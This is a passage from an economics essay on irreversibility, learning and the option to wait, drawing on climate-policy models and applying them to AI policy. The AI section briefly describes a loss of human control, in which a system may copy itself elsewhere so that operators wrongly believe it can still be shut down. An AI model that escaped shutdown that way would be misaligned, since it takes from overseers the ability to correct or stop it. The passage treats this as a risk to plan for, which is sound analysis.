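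When none of the gas disappears, learning matters and favours acting early. Suppose that each cut costs 7.5 percent of GDP. An early cut is worth 7.9 points to a country that will learn and only 5.9 points to one that never will, so only the first should cut now. In Pindyck's loss formula, each extra unit of gas does less harm than the one before, so a first cut is worth more if a second one follows. The country that learns pays for the second cut only when the gas is harmful. In the earlier AI example, the prospect of learning favoured waiting instead.

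Permanence creates an irreversibility effect only if it prevents a choice that someone may later want to make. Suppose a country emits 10 units now and may learn that the total should never exceed 12. It could still emit 2 more, so permanence doesn't restrict its choice. If it may instead learn that the limit should have been 6, the irreversibility matters, because it would need to remove 4 units from the air. Gollier and colleagues doubt that such learning will make people want negative emissions. They think the real problem is having to make very deep cuts later.

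Sunk spending works the same way. A country that would want ten wind farms even if warming proved mild has no reason to regret building the first ten, although it can't get the money back.

According to Gollier and colleagues, Kolstad (1996) and Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that the standard conditions for the irreversibility effect don't apply directly when pollution accumulates. Pindyck groups those two studies with his own 2000 paper and thinks they illustrate the problem but don't show how to formulate climate policy.

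### Epstein's condition

The land example allows only two choices at the first step. Hanemann (1989) pointed out in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the conclusions need modification when development is a matter of degree. Epstein (1980) had already found a general condition for such cases in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*.

Let x be the size of the first step and y the size of the second. The evidence that arrives between them leaves the decision maker with a probability bᵢ for each possible world zᵢ. The best achievable outcome is then

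J(x, b) = max Σ bᵢ U(x, y, zᵢ),

where U is the utility of the outcome and the maximum is over every y that the first step has left open. Epstein's condition concerns J_x, the gain from making the first step slightly larger. Let x* be the best first step when better evidence is coming.

- If J_x(x*, b) is convex in b, better evidence makes the best first step larger or leaves it unchanged.
- If J_x(x*, b) is concave in b, better evidence makes it smaller or leaves it unchanged.
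- If it is neither, the direction depends on the particular evidence.

A convex function curves upwards and a concave one downwards. Better evidence spreads out the beliefs the decision maker might end up with without changing their average, and this raises the average of a convex function of those beliefs. So if the gain from a larger first step is such a function, the average gain rises and the decision maker should take a larger step.

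Epstein applied the condition to a planner who can pave farmland for highways but can't turn highways back into farms. Here x is the amount of farmland left. An extra acre gives no later benefit if the planner will want to pave more land anyway, but some if the planner will wish there were more farmland. J_x is the larger of zero and a linear function of the beliefs, which makes it convex, so better evidence leads the planner to leave more farmland. The evidence affects the first decision only if it helps the planner tell which of these situations will arise. Two findings that would both lead to more paving can be merged into one vague finding without changing that decision.

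The condition also covers sunk spending. Another of Epstein's examples is a producer who can order equipment early at a low price or later at a higher one, but can't cancel an order. Here J_x is concave, so a producer who expects better evidence orders less at first.

### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier and colleagues ask when Epstein's condition supports the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing protection against serious and irreversible damage. They compare two economies that use a product that may be toxic. The damage depends on total consumption. Both economies face the same risk, but scientists in one will learn more about it before the second decision. The comparison tests whether that economy should consume less at first.

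People who expect to learn more from scientists have a reason to consume more now, because they can adjust later to the findings. But their later consumption will also depend more on those findings, and this added uncertainty gives them a reason to consume less now. Which effect is stronger depends on the utility function v, which gives the value that people place on each level of consumption.

Absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how strongly someone prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. Absolute prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how strongly someone responds to a riskier future by saving more. A person can dislike risk without being prudent in this sense. Gollier and colleagues find that better information leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

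The standard case is constant relative risk aversion, in which people react in the same way to a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption, however rich they are. The marginal value of consumption is then v′(c) = c^(−γ), and a higher γ means more risk aversion. Differentiating gives

risk aversion = γ/c and prudence = (γ + 1)/c.

Prudence exceeds twice risk aversion when γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. If γ is 0.5, prudence is 1.5/c and twice risk aversion is 1/c, so the prospect of learning is a reason for more prevention now. If γ is 2, the figures are 3/c and 4/c, so the prospect of learning is a reason for less. If γ is 1, the two are equal and the prospect of learning makes no difference. Pindyck cites estimates from financial markets and consumption data that put γ between 2 and 5 for society as a whole. With those values, expecting scientific progress is a reason for less early prevention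 in this model.

The effect can be small. In a savings problem from Epstein with the same cut-off, a person divides wealth over three periods and earns an uncertain return between the second and third. Suppose savings earn nothing before the second period, the person values all three periods equally, and the later investment returns either all of the money invested or one-ninth of it, with equal probability. If γ is 2, the person initially saves 76.0 percent of their wealth if they will learn the return before the second decision and 76.4 percent if they won't. If γ is 0.5, the prospect of learning raises initial saving from 59.1 to 60.4 percent.

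This is consistent with Pindyck's argument that risk aversion gives early action extra insurance value. Gollier and colleagues keep the risk the same and ask how the right amount of prevention changes when more information is coming. A very risk-averse society can have good reason to do a great deal now, but slightly less than if it expected to learn nothing.

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) think economists have given up on the irreversibility effect too quickly. They argue that the prudence condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may survive when the condition fails. This argument is correct when J_x is neither convex nor concave. It is weaker under constant relative risk aversion, because J_x is then concave for γ below 1 and convex for γ above 1, and Epstein's theorem gives the direction in both cases. A later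 version of their work, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, accepts that the effect fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods, which is equivalent to a high γ with this utility function.

Gollier and Treich conclude that the flexibility argument for precaution has a weak economic basis, because other effects can offset it. For AI, this means that we can't argue for early action just because we will know more later and some harms are permanent. We also need to say which later choices those harms would remove.

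### What people could undo in AI policy

The table applies this to six decisions and outcomes. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or modify the model.

| Decision or outcome | What nobody can undo | What people can still change, and at what cost | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | The release of copies that people have already downloaded | Removing the official download is cheap but does little | The developer and hosting sites; for a full recall, everyone with a copy |
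| Widespread dependence on a system | Harm during use | Users can switch, at a cost that grows as staff lose skills and older systems disappear | Each organisation; governments for essential services |
| Loss of human control | If complete, everything that follows from it | If partial, operators can shut systems down and lose their services | Operators who still control the machines; after a complete loss, nobody |
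| A research grant | Money and working time already spent | The funder can stop later payments at little cost | The funder |
| A testing institute | Set-up costs | A government can close it or change its task, but reopening takes time | The government that funds it |
| A statute that is hard to repeal | Compliance costs and benefits already lost | Amendment takes legislative time and political support | The legislature, or in some countries a court |

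Publishing weights comes closest to developing the valley, because a developer can withhold them now and publish them later, but can't do the reverse. Suppose that publication brings benefits of 10, a year's delay loses 2 of them, and there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a dangerous use that would cause a loss of 60. Publishing now is worth 10 − 6 = 4. If a year of study would settle whether the dangerous use exists, waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If nobody studies the model during that year, waiting is worth only 8 − 6 = 2, and the developer should have published. If the study catches half of the dangerous cases and raises no false alarms, waiting is worth 4.6, barely more than publishing now. (All of this supposes that nobody steals the weights and no rival publishes a similar model.)

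The argument for holding weights back therefore depends on what people do with the time and on the delay losing fairly little. With a conclusive study, publishing now is better once a year's delay loses more than about 5.6 of the 10.

Dependence on AI is more like carbon dioxide, because it builds up through many small decisions and no single user makes it irreversible. A hospital that adopts an AI system for scheduling can go back to its old method in the first month. Five years later, the staff who knew that method may have left. This matters more if the hospital might need to stop using the system faster than it can retrain people. Keeping a manual procedure and practising it once a year takes time and money, but it lets the hospital switch back. Separate models address how much to use a system while learning from its use.

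Loss of human control differs from the other rows because nobody chooses it. Its likelihood depends on earlier decisions, such as giving a system access to money, computers or its own training process. People can reverse most of these decisions while they can still detect a problem and have the authority and technical means to withdraw access. An operator who can't tell whether a system has copied itself elsewhere may wrongly believe that a shutdown is still possible.

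Starting the research grant or the testing institute is the reversible step. A government can close an institute in a single budget, but the staff then take other jobs, and rebuilding the team might take years. So even if the institute looks unnecessary now, the chance of later learning that it is needed is a reason to keep it open. However, if a funded project finds a new way to misuse a model, publishing the finding can't be undone, so the decision to publish belongs with the first row of the table.

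A legislature worried about being stuck with a bad statute can set an expiry date or let a regulator update the technical details. This makes mistakes easier to correct but can weaken the protection. Companies may put off expensive compliance work if they expect the law to lapse, and opponents get another chance to remove a law that works. Making a law hard to repeal is therefore harmful if the law is wrong, but useful if a later legislature would otherwise abandon a good law under pressure.

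### Does extinction settle the matter?

Extinction is the most extreme irreversible loss because it leaves no one to make later choices. One might conclude that any chance of extinction from AI is enough to justify acting early.

The worked example shows how far this is true. Raise the loss from 100 to 10,000, and suppose that an early programme still leaves 20 percent of it. Let r be the share left by a late programme. Starting now is better when

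(1 − p)c < 10,000p(r − 0.2).

With p = 0.2 and c = 8, r needs to be only slightly above 20.3 percent, so even a tiny drop in effectiveness from starting late justifies starting now. For a cheap measure that works better with more time, the size of the loss is therefore almost enough to decide when to start. But if the late programme works just as well, the right side is zero however large the loss is, and waiting is still cheaper. The right side is also zero if neither programme works, so the permanence of extinction is no reason to adopt an early measure that doesn't reduce the risk of it.

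Whether to start now also depends on the probability of the loss. The median sceptic's final estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's study was 0.12 percent. At that probability, starting now is better only if the late programme would leave more than about 87 percent of the loss. This is a rough use of the estimate, which was for an existential catastrophe by 2100.

Some people would object to representing extinction with a finite number because they consider it infinitely bad. Taken literally, this view justifies paying any price for a measure that reduces the probability of extinction at all. It also justifies paying any price for the opposite measure, as long as someone can describe a small chance that it would prevent extinction in some other way. Choosing between the two still requires comparing probabilities.

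Early action can also do permanent harm. If a slowdown delays a treatment for a fatal disease, ending the slowdown won't bring back the people who died in the meantime. In the example above, suppose the measure causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 8 because it permanently gives up benefits of this kind. At p = 0.2, acting early is then better only if r exceeds 60 percent. A temporary restriction that becomes permanent could cause a far larger loss.

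These benefits might include protection from other causes of extinction. Suppose that a slowdown reduces the probability of extinction from AI by 0.2 percentage points, but raises the probability of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 0.3 points because it delays defences. The slowdown then makes extinction more likely. Because the harm is extinction in both cases, its severity doesn't affect the comparison, and people who disagree about the slowdown are disagreeing about two small changes in probability.

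Finally, a protective measure can lock in a mistake. Suppose governments allow only one licensed developer to build the most capable systems. This might prevent reckless competition, but if the licensing tests miss a serious fault, every user has the same faulty system and no other developer to turn to. The measure would then have made an irreversible loss more likely. A licence that expires after three years would let governments correct the error if they found it in time, though it would also give them a regular opportunity to drop a safeguard that was working.

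## What climate models recommended doing first

A government can use the theory of irreversibility to decide whether its early policy should be stricter or looser, but not by how much. Climate modellers tried to estimate the amount, and most of their early estimates were modest.

### The first decade

In their 1992 book, Manne and Richels treated the first step as a choice of energy investments. A government that may later face a carbon limit wants some conservation and low-carbon supply in place beforehand, but not so much that it would regret the expense if the limit never came. Manne and Richels later described the goal as a hedge that "balances the risks of waiting against those of premature action". In the seven-model comparison, where the uncertainty is resolved shortly after 2020, the hedge was small. Gary Yohe, an economist who worked on the same comparison, writes in *Hedging and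 tolerable windows* that guarding against even very damaging but unlikely outcomes added only a small premium to the best carbon tax.

However, the modellers had chosen the date of learning themselves. In *Fixing global carbon emissions*, Yohe and colleagues object that near-term results of this kind depend on "arbitrary assumptions about how and when" knowledge will improve, and they apply this criticism to Yohe's own earlier papers too.

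A long delay can have large effects even when the premium for hedging is small. Manne, Mendelsohn and Richels compared two carbon taxes in the MERGE model, which they describe in Nakicenovic, Nordhaus and colleagues' *Integrative Assessment of Mitigation, Impacts, and Adaptation to Climate Change* (1994). One tax starts at $5 per ton of carbon in 2000 and the other at $1, and both rise by 5 percent a year. The lower tax reaches $5 around 2030, so choosing it is roughly equivalent to waiting thirty years. With the higher tax, the carbon dioxide concentration peaks at 550 parts per million and the temperature stays within 2.5°C of its 1990 level. With the lower tax, the concentration approaches 800 parts per million and warming reaches 4°C.

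The gap comes from a single fuel, synthetic oil made from coal, which the world in this model burns once cheap oil runs out. Synthetic oil costs $8.33 per gigajoule, while a carbon-free substitute costs $16.67. Each gigajoule of synthetic oil emits 0.04 tons of carbon, so the substitute becomes cheaper when the carbon tax passes about $208 a ton. The early tax reaches that level thirty years sooner. These runs don't include learning, so they show how a delay affects the climate but not whether the delay is a mistake.

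Hammitt and colleagues considered only what to do from 1992 to 2002. They compared moderate emissions cuts, which rely on energy conservation alone, with aggressive cuts, which also involve switching to other fuels. After 2002, both policies follow the cheapest path that keeps warming below a chosen limit. Which policy is cheaper depends on that limit and on climate sensitivity.

| Climate sensitivity | Moderate first decade is cheaper if the warming limit is above |
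|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 2.9°C |
| 2.5°C | 2.1°C |
| 1.5°C | 1.5°C |
| 0.5°C | 0.9°C |

With a warming limit of 3°C, moderate cuts are cheaper at all four values of climate sensitivity, so the government doesn't need to know which value is right. With a limit of 2°C, aggressive cuts are cheaper at the two higher values. Better climate science would settle which sensitivity is right but not which limit to choose, because the limit also depends on how much harm people are willing to accept.

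The thresholds show which first-decade policy is cheaper, but Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt (1994), in *The impact of potential abrupt climate changes on near-term policy choices*, describe the difference in cost as comparatively small. Adding abrupt changes in carbon sinks, methane sources, ocean circulation and climate sensitivity raised the long-run cost of dealing with climate change but had little effect on that difference. Only a jump in climate sensitivity moved the thresholds much. Cheaper ways to cut emissions, by contrast, could save a lot whichever policy a government had chosen for the first decade.

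*Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare* (Lempert and Hammitt, 1993) sensibly put research on low-emission technology, institutional reform and technical aid to developing countries ahead of fixed emission targets. Even William Cline, who favoured aggressive abatement, proposed a more moderate first decade while scientists sought further confirmation, as he recounts in *Modelling economically efficient abatement of greenhouse gases*.

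### The dispute over delay

In 1996 the debate turned to concentration targets. The IPCC had drawn emission paths that would stabilise carbon dioxide at various levels, without checking whether the paths made economic sense. In *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) drew new paths to the same levels. These paths stay close to the no-policy path for longer and fall more steeply later.

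Wigley and his co-authors had several reasons to think that cutting emissions later would be cheaper. Money that isn't spent on abatement now can earn a return elsewhere. Low-carbon technology should improve. Existing power stations can run to the end of their lives. Cutting later also allows more emissions in total, because oceans and plants have longer to absorb carbon dioxide emitted early. They warned that this was not a case for doing nothing, since someone has to develop the better technology.

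Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade replied in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement* (1997). They assumed that the cost of abatement depends on how fast emissions change as well as how far they fall, and that nobody yet knows the right target. Earlier cuts look better under those assumptions. Van Wijnbergen and Willems cite them in *Optimal learning on climate change* (2015) for the point that switching away from fossil fuels is likely to cost more if it is done at the last minute.

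Both sides appealed to long-lived capital. Wigley and colleagues saw it as a reason to wait, because scrapping a working power station is wasteful. Ha-Duong and colleagues argued that it favored starting early, since a coal plant built during the wait will still be there when the government wants emissions to fall fast. These arguments are compatible because the first concerns existing plants and the second concerns new ones, so a government could leave the old stations alone and still care about what replaces them.

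A made-up example shows the effect of each assumption separately. A government must cut emissions by a total of 6 units over two periods. Each cut costs the square of its size, and second-period costs count half because of interest and better technology. Some versions add a catch-up cost equal to the square of any increase from the first cut to the second, also counted at half. In others, the required total is either 4 or 8 units with equal probability, and the government learns which before the second cut.

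| | Expected cost with a first cut of 2 | Expected cost with a first cut of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Known total, no catch-up cost | 12 | 13.5 |
| Uncertain total, no catch-up cost | 14 | 15.5 |
| Known total, with catch-up cost | 14 | 13.5 |
| Uncertain total, with catch-up cost | 18 | 16.5 |

The top row represents the position of Wigley and colleagues, and there the smaller first cut costs 1.5 less. Uncertainty about the total raises both costs equally, so the gap stays at 1.5. Including the catch-up cost reverses the ranking. Uncertainty adds to the case for cutting early only when that cost is included, because a government that started with 2 and learns that it needs 8 has to triple its effort at once.

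The size of the catch-up cost matters more than whether there is one. The larger first cut is better once the catch-up cost is more than three-quarters of what the table assumes if the total is known, or half if the total is uncertain.

The date of learning can also reverse the ranking. If the answer comes only after the second cut and the government insists on being safe, it must plan for 8. A first cut of 3 is then cheaper, at 21.5 against 22, even with no catch-up cost. Wigley and colleagues took each target as given, so they were in effect doing a learn-then-act calculation for each one. That suits comparing paths to an agreed target, but in 1996 governments had not agreed on one.

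### When the prospect of learning matters

People who prefer to wait often give a simpler reason. The economist David Friedman writes in *Climate* that "Uncertainty that will be reduced over time is an argument against immediate action." He argues that better information later will help people decide which precautions are worth taking.

Webster's condition for when the prospect of learning makes no difference can be written as a formula. Let x₁ be today's emissions, x₂ tomorrow's, θ the unknown severity of the damage, and C₂(x₁, x₂, θ) tomorrow's total cost. If

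∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0,

today's best choice is the same whether or not anyone will learn θ. Today's emissions may still do plenty of damage tomorrow, but they don't change what the government should do about it then.

When the expression isn't zero, learning can favor either more or less early action. Suppose a city has a one-half chance of facing severe warming. Later it can build a flood barrier for 60, which prevents damage of 100 if the warming is severe. If the city first learns whether the warming will be severe, it will build the barrier only if so. If it never learns, it won't build the barrier, since the expected benefit is only 50.

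Today the city is considering three small measures. Each costs 3 and is worth up to 8 if the warming is severe.

| Measure today | Net gain if the city will learn | Net gain if it never learns |
|---|---|---|
| Heat shelters, which prevent 8 of harm unrelated to flooding | 1 | 1 |
| Surveying the barrier's route, which makes the barrier 8 cheaper | 1 | −3 |
| Raising some houses, which prevents 8 of flood damage that the barrier would also prevent | −3 | 1 |

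The shelters have no effect on the barrier decision, so whether the city expects to learn is irrelevant to them. The survey is worth paying for only if the city expects to learn. Otherwise the city will never build the barrier, because even at 52 it costs more than its expected benefit. Raising houses is worthwhile only if the city does not expect to learn. The city's knowledge and the coming evidence are the same in all three rows, so "we will know more later" cannot by itself be a reason to delay or to hurry.

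Friedman does accept that if people are confident a ton of carbon dioxide does at least $5 of damage, any cut costing less than that per ton is worth making now. He also cites an estimate by Nordhaus that waiting fifty years would cost $4.1 trillion, which Friedman calculates is under a tenth of a percent of world output per year. If that estimate is right, his argument for waiting depends mostly on the low cost of delay. At ten times the cost, waiting would be much less attractive, however much scientists were about to learn.

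Webster tested his condition in the MIT Integrated Global System Model, which links a twelve-region model of the world economy to a simplified climate model. Industrialised countries choose one limit on emission growth for 2010 to 2019 and another for 2020 to 2100. The uncertain factors are climate sensitivity, how fast the ocean absorbs heat and carbon, and how much damage warming does. Each has a 20 percent chance of taking its worse value.

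When the countries learn all three in 2020, they have an 80 percent chance of choosing higher emissions than they would have without learning, a 14 percent chance of choosing lower emissions, and a 6 percent chance of choosing the same level. Learning therefore nearly always changes the second decision, but the first decision is to set no limit whether or not they learn.

Learning still almost never mattered when Webster lengthened the first period to forty years and varied the discount rate from 0 to 10 percent. In one of the rare exceptions, he raised the probabilities of high climate sensitivity and slow ocean uptake to 85 percent each and the probability of high damage above 95 percent. Experts did not consider probabilities like these plausible, and even then the prospect of learning led to stricter limits at first.

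Webster's explanation is that the two periods barely interact in this model. Some new capital can't move out of carbon-intensive industries later, and a warmer ocean absorbs carbon more slowly, but both effects are weak. Most other models of the time also left out shifts in ocean circulation and the possibility that a carbon price speeds up innovation, because nobody knew how large these effects were. He concluded that such models were inadequate for deciding whether learning matters.

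He then added a crude link of his own, in which stricter early policy makes low abatement costs more likely later. With this link, the prospect of learning did change the recommended first step. Early limits became stricter if expected damage was moderate and looser if it was high. When countries expect moderate damage, they mainly need to prepare for finding out that it is severe. If they already expect severe damage, the main concern is finding out that they spent too much.

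Webster suspected that the public argument over whether to act now or wait was about costs and damage, not about how much scientists would learn. People who think the damage will be small and abatement expensive want to wait, and people who think the opposite want to start now.

### Thresholds and late catastrophes

Most of these models assume that damage grows smoothly. In MERGE, for instance, doubling the warming quadruples the damage. Tipping points, where the climate system shifts abruptly and can't shift back, were the obvious addition.

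*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a planner who doesn't know which temperature will trigger a tipping point but learns from the system's response each period. If warming reaches a new level without triggering it, the planner knows that level is safe. The possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax, by more as time passes, and lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. Lempert and colleagues had found that abrupt changes hardly affected policy in the first decade. The results are compatible because the earlier comparison takes the temperature limit as given and leaves out how a tipping point would affect the choice of limit.

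Daniel, Litterman and Wagner get a very different time profile in *Declining CO2 price paths* (2019), where the carbon price starts high and is expected to fall. They treat carbon dioxide as a financial asset with a negative expected return, and their planner is strongly averse to risk. The price is expected to fall because cuts are worth more as insurance while little is known, and because technology makes them cheaper later. Aldy and Zeckhauser report that the initial price exceeds $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, compared with nearly $36 in a 2017 estimate from DICE. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner follow the same approach in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (2024) and also find that the risk of high long-run damage justifies stringent cuts in the near term.

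A carbon price that starts above $100 and then falls is hard to reconcile with the "small premium" recommended in the 1990s. Different assumptions about risk aversion explain a good part of the gap, since a planner who cares mainly about average outcomes will pay little extra for insurance. Any quoted price should therefore come with the level of risk aversion the model assumed.

In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the planner finds out about a threshold soon after crossing it. But an ice sheet might take decades to show that it has started to collapse. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026), a manuscript for the *Review of Economic Studies*, covers this case. In its model, exceeding an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay, and the planner can't observe the trigger. Liski and Salanié use "legacy" to mean the probability that past actions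 have already triggered the catastrophe.

The legacy falls as time passes without a catastrophe, at a speed that depends on the delay. Suppose the last rise in emissions had a 20 percent chance of triggering a collapse, that the average delay is 20 years, and that the collapse is equally likely in any year once triggered. After 20 quiet years, the probability that one is on its way is still about 8 percent. If the average delay were 5 years, it would be under half a percent. (The formula is πe^(−t/D) / (1 − π + πe^(−t/D)), where π is the initial probability, t the quiet time and D the average delay.)

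Liski and Salanié find that whether a higher legacy justifies more caution depends on whether restraint would still help once the catastrophe is on its way. They compare two stock levels. The first is the level at which a planner who saw each experiment's result immediately would stop increasing the stock. The second is the level a planner would want if they knew the catastrophe was coming.

If the second level is higher, restraint does little to reduce the damage, and a higher legacy makes the planner less cautious because it is better to enjoy the benefits while they last. If the second level is lower, a higher legacy justifies deeper cuts at first. The planner may then let the stock rise again as years pass without incident, so a policy can be tightened and later relaxed without anyone having changed their values or made a mistake.

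### Cutting emissions to find out

In all the models so far, the planner either receives information or gains it incidentally. Van Wijnbergen and Willems ask what a planner should do to produce information, and they address people who doubt that humans cause global warming.

Their sceptic considers two possibilities. Either emissions c raise the temperature by βc per period, or the temperature rises by α per period whatever anyone emits. Random weather of up to ε in either direction blurs the difference. If the two theories predict the same warming at current emissions, more years of the same emissions will never separate them. Changing emissions would, and the probability of learning the truth within one period is

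P = |α − βc| / 2ε, up to a maximum of 1.

In one of Van Wijnbergen and Willems's numerical cases (α = 2, β = 7, ε = 0.6), the theories agree when emissions are 2/7, or about 0.29. Cutting emissions to 0.2 or raising them to 0.37 gives an even chance of learning the truth. They conclude that even sceptics should favour cuts. If a sceptic raises emissions and then learns that they do harm, the gas is already in the air, whereas after a cut the world can still burn the fuel later if emissions prove harmless.

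In this example, some sceptics should cut emissions more than believers. A believer emits 1/7, or about 0.14. By the model's equation, a sceptic who gives each theory a 50 percent chance emits about 0.12. A sceptic who ignored the prospect of learning would emit 0.29.

The case for changing emissions is stronger than the case for cutting them, though. For the same sceptic, expected utility is about −1.85 with the cut, −1.91 with a rise to 0.46, and −2.25 with no change. (These figures omit constants common to all three, so only the differences matter.) The increase does almost as well as the cut, and would do better if cutting were slightly more costly. The model also leaves out the cost of abatement equipment that turns out to be useless. Van Wijnbergen and Willems acknowledge this and suggest a temporary carbon tax, which firms can respond to by burning less fuel without building anything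 permanent.

The experiment would also be slow, because research cited in the paper suggests that it takes about 15 years of data to attribute a change in temperature to a change in emissions. And it has no value for someone already certain that warming is natural. But something like it has worked before. From the 1960s, people argued over whether industry was making Norway's lakes and rivers acidic. Governments cut sulphur emissions sharply anyway, the acidity fell some years later, and the argument mostly ended.

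### Would restraint in AI be as informative?

Cutting emissions is informative because, under the sceptic's rival theory, warming would continue regardless. People who doubt that AI is dangerous usually predict that the harm won't happen. If nobody builds or uses a system, both sides expect no harm from it, so the absence of harm doesn't show which side is right.

The formula gives the same answer when the rival theory is that AI use causes no harm, so that α is zero. The probability of learning the truth is then βc/2ε. With the same values for β and ε, it is 58 percent when use (c) is 0.1, 29 percent when use is 0.05, and zero when there is no use. Using AI less now reduces what people learn, so a general pause is a poor way to learn about the dangers of systems that don't exist yet.

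Restraint could help identify the cause of harms that people already observe but explain differently. Suppose online fraud is rising and people disagree about whether a particular AI tool is responsible. Withdrawing the tool from half its regions would help settle the question, much as the sulphur cuts did. Even then, criminals might switch to another tool, and the fraud would continue although AI was causing it.

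The other part of van Wijnbergen and Willems's argument, reversibility, applies more easily to AI. A developer that withholds a model's weights can release them later, but the information then has to come from some other source.

### What other fields can take from these models

The carbon prices above disagree with one another and can't guide spending on AI safety, but the sources of their disagreement are useful. Wigley and colleagues and Ha-Duong and colleagues considered the same uncertain climate, but they differed because only one group included the cost of catching up quickly. Webster's recommended first step stayed the same when he varied his probabilities widely, but it changed when he added a link between early policy and later costs. The assumed date of learning also affects the first step, and modellers often chose it with little evidence.

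The probability of harm still matters, but the fact that people are uncertain about it matters much less. The break-even lead time in the worked example was four years, so two people who both put the danger at 20 percent should disagree about starting now if one thinks the programme takes two years to work and the other thinks six. They could learn more by finding out how long similar programmes have taken than by arguing further about the 20 percent.

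## The option to wait before regulating AI

A government that hasn't regulated AI this year can still do so next year. Opponents of early rules use an idea from finance, the real option, to argue that this freedom is worth something. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a costly and hard-to-reverse commitment later. For example, a company with an empty plot of land can build a factory on it now or later, but can't get the money back once it has built. The company shouldn't build as soon as the factory is worth slightly more than it costs, because if it waits a year, it might learn that the factory would be a mistake.

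### How far the benefit must exceed the cost

The standard rule appears in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A company can pay a sunk cost C at any time to obtain a benefit V, whose value rises and falls at random. It should invest once V reaches

V* = β/(β − 1) × C.

The number β measures how much the company loses by holding out for more. If it raises its target for V by 1 percent, it will have to wait longer on average, and the present value of a dollar received on reaching the target falls by about β percent. To find β, take the positive solution of

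½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0.

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the typical size of the random percentage changes in V over a year. The cost of delay, δ, is the interest rate minus the average growth rate of V. It equals r if V doesn't grow on average, and is higher than r if V tends to shrink.

With an interest rate of 4 percent, a cost of delay of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, the equation reduces to β(β − 1) = 2. So β is 2, and the company should wait until the benefit is twice the cost. If the cost of delay is 12 percent, β rises to about 5.37 and the threshold falls to 1.23 times the cost. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), an early paper on the subject, also found a threshold of two in simulations with "surprisingly reasonable parameter values".

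Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, explain the rule as a choice between a larger benefit and an earlier one. Suppose the cost is 10, the benefit is worth 10 today, and β is 2. A company that waits until the benefit reaches V gains V − 10, but discounting for the wait multiplies that gain by (10/V)². Waiting for 15 is worth 2.2 today, waiting for 20 is worth 2.5, and waiting for 30 is worth 2.2.

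The table gives the threshold, as a multiple of the cost, for other values. The interest rate is 4 percent throughout.

| Volatility | Cost of delay 4% | Cost of delay 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 3.73 | 1.82 |

How long to wait depends on the cost of delay as well as on uncertainty. More uncertainty always raises the threshold for investing, but a company with a volatility of 40 percent and a high cost of delay should invest sooner than one with a volatility of 20 percent and a low cost of delay.

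For a regulator, C is what a rule costs companies and their customers, and V is the harm it prevents. The programme in the worked example costs 8 and prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 80 = 16, so its ratio of V to C is exactly at the threshold of 2. I wouldn't read much into that, because the formula assumes that the benefit changes gradually and that the regulator can observe it. An AI danger might appear all at once, or make regulation useless before anyone reacts. An 8 percent chance each year that the opportunity to act disappears would lower the threshold from 2 to 1.5.

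### Rinehart's case for holding back

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the idea to AI bills. It was written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. Rinehart argues that when government falls further behind companies in a new market, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise, since a rule written too early may address the wrong ones. Regulators have what he calls a "regulatory real option", meaning that they can act now or keep their authority in reserve. The value of a new rule therefore includes its effect on later flexibility as well as its immediate benefits and costs.

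He also argues that AI would still be governed while lawmakers wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and also points to discrimination cases, consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. A new statute is only one way to govern, and he thinks it is often the least efficient in a fast-changing industry.

Rinehart accepts that waiting has a downside for companies, which want to know what the law will require. He thinks this helps explain why Meta supports a federal law on children's apps. But he thinks badly designed state laws, passed in a hurry to provide certainty, could be worse than none. Critics say the risks are too high to wait. He replies that regulators already have strong tools, that speculative risks are a federal matter, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

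His argument needs five premises, though he doesn't set them out this way:

- Nobody can yet say what AI systems will be able to do or which harms will follow.
- This uncertainty will shrink during the wait.
- Rules written later will still work.
- Rules written early are costly to undo.
- Little is lost in the meantime.

### Testing the premises

Few people dispute that AI capabilities are uncertain. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock share Rinehart's distrust of rules based on predictions. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping. The personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost at once.

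Whether the uncertainty will shrink is less clear. A climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) shows how much depends on it. A planner chooses what share μ of emissions to cut. The cut costs θμ², and the remaining emissions do harm of α(1 − μ) times the climate sensitivity. Waiting for evidence before choosing μ lowers the expected cost by

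(α²/4θ) × (variance before the evidence − variance after it).

The gain from waiting to regulate AI is zero if the new evidence leaves experts as unsure as before. The planner should act now if waiting would cause enough irreversible harm, even if it would also produce good evidence. Evaluators can learn quickly about AI systems' software skills but only slowly about the actual harm from these systems, so the gain from waiting differs between dangers.

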